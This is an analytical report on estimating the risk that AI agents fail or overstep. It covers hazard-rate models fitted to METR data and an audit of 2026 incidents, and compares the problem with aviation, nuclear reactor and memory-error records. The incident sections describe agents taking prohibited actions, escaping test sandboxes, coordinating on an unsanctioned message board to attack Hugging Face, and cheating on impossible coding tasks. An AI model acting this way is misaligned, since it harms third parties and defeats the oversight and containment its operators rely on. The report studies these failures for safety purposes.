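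Ord drew this curve over METR's results for 170 tasks and judged by eye that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was within the noise and asked for a formal test. He also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant rate allows. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which at a constant rate implies 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

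In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted a *Weibull* curve, which adds a shape parameter to the constant rate. The failure rate is constant if the shape is 1, falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Persuaded by these results, Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the shape for agents at about 0.6.

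The table shows why the choice of curve matters. In each column the agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. The METR column uses a slope that matches the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length for a person | Constant rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
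| 12 hours | 0.02% | 5% | 8% |

Between 15 minutes and four hours, the last two columns are hard to tell apart with a few hundred tasks. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The curves diverge at high reliability. In this example, the agent reaches 99% success on tasks of about 36 seconds under METR's type of curve and about three seconds under the Weibull. Estimating the chance of a one-in-a-billion failure from these data means extrapolating far beyond the range where they can show which curve fits better.

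Zhao raises a more basic objection, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall during a task, even if it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. A constant rate over the whole set would give 20% at two hours, but the mixture gives 36%, because almost all the successes come from the easier tasks.

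Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations. In this example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, which equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task. These chances are equal whenever the failure rate is constant within each task, whatever the mix of tasks. If the failure rate rises during tasks, two one-hour runs both succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, and if it falls, less often.

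Zhao applied the test to about 65,000 METR runs in two data releases. None of the main tests gave clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older release, the results for all five leading models contradicted a constant or falling rate. In the newer one, the results contradicted such a rate for three of the five models that Zhao could test with runs started at different times, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test assumes that runs are independent once the task is known, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer.

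The time a task takes humans may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. The failure rate could appear to rise because tasks get harder faster than they get longer, even if errors don't build up.

The dispute affects how testers can use short runs. A risk per action measured over 20 steps will be too low for a run of 2,000 steps if the rate rises within a run, and too high if the rate falls. METR's data also record failure at the task, which is usually harmless. For example, an agent fails if it gives up on a clean-up job, but may pass if it finishes the job by deleting the wrong folder.

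### Runs that can end in several ways

A more direct method is to record the step at which each run goes wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can claim a reward early or hold out for up to 20 steps. It estimates the chance that an agent still holding out will give in at each step, and lets that chance vary by step.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, extends the idea to runs that can end in several ways. At each attempt, an agent may finish its task properly (with chance s), stop safely or ask for help (g), or have an effect outside its permitted scope (e). Otherwise it tries again, up to K attempts. If these chances stay constant and h = s + g + e, the probability that the run ends with an effect outside its scope is (e/h)(1 − (1 − h)ᴷ).

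Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each attempt and up to 1,000 attempts. If nothing else could end the run, it would overstep in 63% of runs. If it also has a 1% chance of finishing at each attempt, that falls to 9%, because most runs end before anything goes wrong. If the task is impossible, the agent can't finish, so the chance returns to 63% unless the agent sometimes stops by itself. A 1% chance of stopping at each attempt brings it back to 9%.

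Giving many agents an impossible task therefore raises the risk for all of them at once, and giving them an option to stop can lower it. Bouke cites *ImpossibleBench*, in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of contradictory coding tasks, and on 9% when it could refer the task to a person. Bouke cautions that the option may also have changed how often the model tried to cheat. An option to stop also has to work. In one incident, a misconfiguration blocked the command that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used to abort its task, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

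Bouke splits e into the chance that an agent attempts something outside its scope and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so the environment stopped it in about half of the runs where it tried. A gap in a shared environment makes such attempts more likely to succeed for every agent that works there, whichever company built the model.

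Bouke treats independence among several agents as an assumption that needs its own support, even when the agents can't communicate. Without that support, we can use only the limits that hold no matter how the agents depend on one another.

### The incidents of 2026

Bouke audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside their permitted scope. The incidents suggest that agents can fail together because they run the same model, work in the same environment, or influence each other directly. Most cases involve at least two of these.

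In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. These actions occurred in only 10 runs, whereas about 18 runs would have been affected if the actions had been scattered at random. This clustering fits the block model, in which one misunderstanding leads to several bad steps. One model took 17 of the 19 actions, which fits an uncertain per-action risk p that differs between models, although calculating that model's rate would require knowing how many runs it made.

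There were other causes too. According to Bouke, the Institute found runs in which a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe its task had no solution. Bouke lists this among the cases in which several agents shared a channel.

Incidents involving Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 all arose in evaluations by the same contractor, Irregular. In all three, Bouke records that a test environment that should have been isolated had open internet access, and that the test target matched a real system. Three developers trained these models separately, so a flaw introduced by only one of them can't explain the pattern, but a common cause in the testing arrangement can. Using models from several companies would not have helped, because they were all tested behind the same faulty boundary.

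The models still behaved differently once they had outside access. Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions when it recognised that the target was real, while Bouke records that Claude Opus 4.7 did not stop. The shared environment gave them the same opportunity, but the harm also depended on how each model acted. In 19 of the 22 incidents, agents had the same open access to the outside from an environment that was supposed to be closed.

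In the July 2026 evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. It also reports "thousands" of agents, which is higher than the investigators' count.

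Separate sandboxes should have made the runs more independent, but the message board undid that. This case resembles contagion the most, but it doesn't give a value for r, the number of further failures each failure triggers, because a message on a shared board can reach many agents at once and some agents may have arrived at the same plan by themselves.

The agents also had tasks in common. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. That fits the arithmetic for impossible tasks, where many agents get stuck in the same way at the same time. Participation also varied with reasoning effort. In OpenAI's data, it rose from close to zero at low effort to about 7% at the highest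 level, and an operator can choose that level for thousands of runs at once.

About 500 of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack. In a LessWrong thread on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader quotes the reasoning of an agent that refused to take part and called another agent's activity malicious. So even among agents with the same task and the same messages, behavior was only partly correlated. Partial correlation is enough to cause harm that needs many participants, as in the earlier example of the electricity network.

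Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents had improvised a shared channel that the environment was not supposed to provide. This doesn't show that agents always communicate when they fail together, because if many do so without communicating, investigators may record the failures as separate cases or miss the link.

### Why the incidents give no rate

The 22 incidents don't give a meaningful rate per action. Dividing them by a billion actions a day over the audit's 21 months gives about one in 29 billion, but the billion a day is an estimate for agents in general use, and only one of the incidents happened in ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training. A proper rate would need the number of runs in those tests, which the incident reports don't include.

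Reports written after a breach also leave out the attempts that the boundary stopped, so readers can't tell whether agents rarely try to overstep or try often and rarely succeed. Published research has the same gap. Of the 102 evaluations of agent safety that Bouke audited, only 23 even partly separated blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 didn't distinguish running out of attempts from failing. None published everything needed to estimate the full set of chances.

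The unit of counting is also unsettled. The July attack can be counted as one incident, 700 participating agents or many thousands of actions, and each choice gives a different p, as in the earlier example of blocks of 1,000 actions.

Developers also decide what the public learns, and when. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the web edition of the investigators' report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. That supports their account of the July events but doesn't show how often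 similar incidents happened at other times. METR says finding out would require access to the training data and software to search it for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Delays in detection and disclosure also distort the trend. Most events in the audit took place from April to July 2026, and most disclosures came from July to September. One event, involving an Australian statistics portal, took place on 18 June. The developer detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. A rise in reports over the summer could therefore mean that agents misbehaved more, that developers started looking harder after July, or both.

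A rate measured in tests can be too high or too low for deployed agents. Many of the tested agents were told to break into computer systems, so attacking the wrong one was a small step from their assigned work. Their rate would probably be too high for an agent that sorts invoices. But a deployed agent may have passwords and live customer data that a test agent lacks, and there may be no one reading its logs.

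Controlled experiments could separate effects that are mixed together in the incidents. Bouke proposes giving groups of agents the same total number of attempts, letting agents share findings in some groups and keeping them apart in others. If the sharing groups overstepped more often, contact itself would be adding risk. Repeating the experiment with tasks known to be solvable, and with different models in each group, would help separate the effect of contact from the effects of the environment and the model.

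## How the same arithmetic fared for aircraft, reactors and computer hardware

AI developers publish no record that counts both agents' actions and their failures. Comparable records exist for aircraft, nuclear reactors and computer memory, going back years or decades. They show how closely engineers' estimates of tiny risks matched actual failure rates, and where the estimates went wrong.

### The aviation target

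Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each *catastrophic failure condition*, a fault or combination of faults that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them. This gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system faults together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

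European regulators wrote in *AMJ 25.1309* that they chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". Without it, analysts would have to calculate the risk from every system in the aircraft before they could tell whether a design met the overall limit.

This division works even if the 100 conditions are not independent, because the chance of at least one event never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Independence does matter within each condition, since most require several parts to fail together. The FAA warns that this independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks manufacturers to look for ways it could fail. Neighbouring equipment might interfere, a fire or bird strike might disable several systems at once, or a single design or maintenance error might affect every copy of a part.

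The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems, except in very narrow circumstances. It also doesn't accept a calculated risk of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

For AI agents, the way the limit was derived is more useful than the limit itself, since a one-in-a-billion risk per action still means about one catastrophe a day at the volume assumed earlier. Suppose people accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and all the risk lies in the 8 million irreversible calls a day estimated earlier. Each call could then carry a risk of at most one in 290 billion. Dividing that equally among 100 kinds of catastrophe would leave one in 29 trillion for each. Aircraft engineers can list an aircraft's failure conditions because they know what each system is for, but nobody has a comparable list for an agent that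 can run any command.

The rule against single failures is easier to apply to AI agents because it requires no estimate of p. It would prohibit the setup at PocketOS, where one call deleted both a database and its backups.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down, apparently because of false data from a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the aircraft had two of these sensors but MCAS relied on only one, contrary to an FAA requirement. MCAS was only part of the cause. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues that played a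 role in the accidents.

Several safeguards failed before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says a repair firm returned a sensor to service with a 21-degree error, and the test after installation missed it. An alert should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The pilots were the remaining safeguard. Boeing assumed they would identify and correct a false activation within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about that test.

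On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the first crash, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a correct response to a false activation by 99 crews in 100. By then the FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots of the recovery procedure, but the order didn't mention MCAS (FlightGlobal, 2019).

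If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Assuming 3,000 flight hours per aircraft a year, that is one crash per 29 million hours, about 35 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. Even at that maximum rate, the fleet would have had a 35% chance of at least one crash from this cause in 30 years.

The same estimate implies a much lower risk over a few months. The House Transportation Committee describes it as one crash every two years, but that is an average over the fleet's life, and in early 2019 the fleet had only 387 aircraft. The aircraft kept flying, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. With about 400 aircraft in service on average until then, the chance of another crash before the fix comes to between 2% and 3%. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, said the agency made the estimate to help decide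 how quickly to require the fix, according to FlightGlobal.

The second crash came 97 days after the estimate. Even if all 387 aircraft had flown throughout that period, the estimate implies only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. So either the FAA was unlucky or its estimate was too low. The House committee suspects that the assumption about pilots was wrong, given how the test pilot had struggled. If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, and the rest of the estimate was right, the expected number of crashes over the fleet's life would have been 750, and the chance of a second crash within those 97 days would have been about 40%.

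Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. That agreement adds little if both rested on the same assumption about pilots.

In February 2019 an FAA official told two committee chairs that the Indonesian crash was a "one-off". The agency grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 13 March after satellite data showed "the possibility of a shared cause" for the two crashes, according to Hiiraan Online's *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* (2020). A crash caused by a design fault raises the estimated risk of every aircraft with that design, while one caused by an isolated fault has little bearing on the others.

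Like aircraft of the same type, copies of a model share a design, so after the first serious failure developers should look for a common flaw before they call it a one-off. Agents build up exposure far faster than aircraft. At 20 million runs a day, a flaw that causes harm in one run in a million would do so about 20 times on the first day, while the second 737 MAX crash came months after the first. Those early cases help developers find the flaw only if someone notices them. A developer can also withdraw a model from its own servers more quickly than regulators can ground a fleet, but it can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

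Other features of aviation apply less well to AI agents. Airliners keep nearly the same design for decades, so experience with one aircraft applies to the next, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Aircraft also need approval from an independent regulator before they carry passengers. The 737 MAX had that approval, which shows how much certification depends on what the manufacturer discloses.

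### Core melts, predicted and observed

Nuclear engineers usually predict accidents with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the chains of faults that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails and combine the figures. In an early example from 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). The company assumed that three major subsystems would each fail once in 100 years, independently of one another, and multiplied the three rates.

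Raju compared later predictions with the world's record through 2012. Commercial reactors had eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Three of the eight were at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Counting those three as a single accident gives six accidents, or one per 2,541 reactor-years.

Other counts give similar rates. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten events in more than 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, counting Fukushima once. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. The next table applies each rate to ten years of operation by the 449 reactors running at the end of 2021. It also includes the goal set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and predictions for three reactor designs that Raju examined,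 the French EPR, the American AP1000 and the Russian VVER. The chances assume that accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate.

| Source of the rate | Reactor-years per accident | Expected number in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizing Energy, Fukushima as one | 1,900 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 1,906 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 2,541 | 1.8 | 83% |
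| Rose and Sweeting | 3,704 | 1.2 | 70% |
| NRC goal for predicted core damage | 10,000 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Prediction for the EPR | 1.4 million | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Prediction for the AP1000 | 2 million | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Prediction for the VVER | 10 million | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

The observed rates differ by a factor of two, depending on what counts as core damage and how many accidents Fukushima counts as. They differ from the three predictions by a factor of several hundred to several thousand.

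### One tsunami, three reactors

Raju says it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because each of the three reactors contributes its own operating years to the total. That is right for estimating the expected number of damaged cores. For estimating the chance of at least one accident somewhere, counting Fukushima once is better, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The 91% chance in Raju's first row is therefore higher than his data support.

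The choice changes the rate by only a third, and the assumption of independence matters far more. If reactors failed independently at one per 2,541 years, the chance that three particular reactors would all melt in the same year would be about one in 16 billion. Risk assessments that treat each reactor separately can get every rate right and still miss such an event. Insurers, emergency planners and others who must deal with several meltdowns at once need to know about the shared cause.

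Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators had the same weakness. Raju assumes each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year and calculates that, if they were independent, 12 of the 13 would fail together about once in 85 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Analysts can use the beta factor to allow for such common causes, but they still have to recognise that one wave could reach every generator.

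The From the New World blog post *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* points out that scale can push a probability towards 0 as well as towards 1, since the chance that 20 coins all land on heads is below one in a million. This is correct for harm that needs many independent failures, and it is why engineers add backups. But 12 generators on the same stretch of coast aren't independent, because one event could disable them all.

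### Does the record contradict the predictions?

Raju argues that the accident record contradicts the predicted rates. He starts by assuming that every accident rate is equally plausible, then calculates the probability, given the record, that the true rate is as low as predicted. For the VVER reactor, that probability is about 4 in 10²⁴ if Fukushima counts as one accident and about 1 in 10³¹ if it counts as three. The first figure is safer to quote because his formula assumes that accidents are independent, but his argument holds with either.

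Defenders can reply that the predictions apply to new designs, and that the reactors that melted were older. Raju allowed for this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially with experience, by a factor of up to 50. The chance that the EPR's predicted core-damage rate is right then rises, but only to about one in 100 billion. That result depends heavily on the cap of 50. With the full fiftyfold improvement, six accidents would imply a current rate of about one per 32,000 reactor-years, some 40 times the rate predicted for the EPR. Someone who believes that a new design is a thousand times safer than the old ones rejects that cap, and the record of older reactors can't settle the disagreement.

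Rose and Sweeting found little or no effect of learning from past accidents on reactor safety, depending on which database they used. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of nuclear accidents, so they relied on lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Their results are weak evidence for or against a fiftyfold improvement.

In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, distinguished the two kinds of estimate. Global statistics count core damage at whole plants, whatever the cause, while a risk assessment calculates a rate from identified accident scenarios and component data. The global record pools Chernobyl with French reactors from the 1960s and an East German one that melted soon after it opened, so it doesn't describe any particular plant. A risk assessment does, but it includes only the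 scenarios that analysts thought of. After Fukushima, Japan's regulator required reactor operators to carry out and disclose risk assessments every five years, according to Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues.

The predictions were therefore wrong for the reactors that have operated so far, which casts strong doubt on the method that produced them. The record can't show that any new design misses its target, and the new reactors can't run long enough to show that they meet it. By the rule of three, demonstrating the EPR's predicted rate would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without core damage, or roughly 9,400 years for 449 reactors.

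Near misses supply more evidence than meltdowns. The NRC reviewed 64,446 incident reports from plant operators, covering 1969 to 2010, and estimated how close each incident came to core damage. Three incidents had a chance of at least one in ten, five had between one in 100 and one in ten, and 26 had between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Another 747 had smaller chances, down to one in a million. Multiplying the number of incidents in each group by the lowest and highest chances in its range gives a total of about 0.4 to 4.5 expected core melts. Raju lists one in the United States, at Three Mile Island. The check is loose, because the top group presumably includes that accident, but it uses hundreds of incidents instead of one.

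AI developers could score agents' near misses in the same way, for example by estimating how likely a blocked deletion would have been to cause serious harm. They would need to report blocked attempts consistently, which Bouke's audit suggests they rarely do. Agents' failures are also harder to predict than reactor accidents, which follow known physics. Engineers can calculate what happens when a reactor's cooling stops, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. The world has hundreds of reactors, while agents take perhaps a billion actions a day, so accidents would disprove an overconfident prediction about agents much sooner.

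### Errors in computer memory

Computer memory performs huge numbers of operations, and its errors aren't rare, though people seldom notice them. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* covers most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Memory modules (removable boards of memory chips) averaged nearly 4,000 correctable errors a year, and about a third of machines had at least one.

Most servers can correct these errors because they store extra check bits with each block of data. When the machine reads the block, it recalculates the checks, and the pattern of mismatches shows which single bit is wrong so the machine can flip it back. Standard codes correct one wrong bit and detect two. Stronger ones can correct four adjacent bits, which is enough to recover the data when a whole chip of a common type fails. Some servers also scan their memory during idle time and repair single errors before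 a second can appear in the same block. If an error is too large to correct, Google shuts the machine down and replaces the module.

Error correction reduced the number of errors far more than it reduced the share of machines affected. Between 0.05% and 0.4% of modules had an uncorrectable error in a year, depending on the type of machine. Compared with 4,000 corrected errors per module, that is very roughly one uncorrectable error for every one to eight million corrected ones. The share of machines with at least one error fell much less, from about a third before correction to 1.3% after it. The two reductions differ because errors cluster. Among modules with errors, the worst 20% had over 94% of the total, so correction removes thousands of errors from a few bad modules without changing the number of good ones.

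This clustering also limits how well the codes work. If errors struck each bit independently at the average rate measured at Google, about 50,000 per billion hours for every million bits, two bits in a 72-bit block, a common size, would fail in the same hour only once for every 560 million single errors. Uncorrectable errors were far more frequent than that, even though some machines could correct more than one bit. The researchers concluded that lasting physical defects cause most errors, and one defect can spoil several bits at once. Machines without the stronger codes tended to have more uncorrectable errors, and the researchers think the weaker codes are the reason.

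These rates were much higher than laboratory tests had predicted. Earlier studies, most of them accelerated experiments, found 200 to 5,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit, while Google's machines averaged at least 25,000. High temperatures increase errors in the laboratory, but had little effect in Google's data centres once the researchers accounted for how heavily each machine was used. Agent evaluations face the same difficulty, because testers may vary the conditions they think matter while real use exposes the model to others.

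Even after correction, a failure rate of 1.3% a year means that a fleet of 100,000 such machines would have one shut down about every seven hours. Google can tolerate this because each failure is visible, affects one machine and costs little to repair. The system works at enormous volume without perfect memory chips because the error-correcting code makes most errors harmless, and most of the rest only stop a machine.

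An agent could use the same approach. A server could move deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days, and an agent could stop when a check fails instead of trying another route. But a memory error has an exact definition, since a bit should read the same as when the machine last wrote it. Nothing stored with a folder shows whether the agent was right to delete it, and a check that uses another model to decide may make the same mistake. Holding the files for 30 days works even if nobody knows at the time whether the deletion was wrong. It doesn't help with actions such as sending an email or changing a dose of medicine, where the harm may come before anyone looks.
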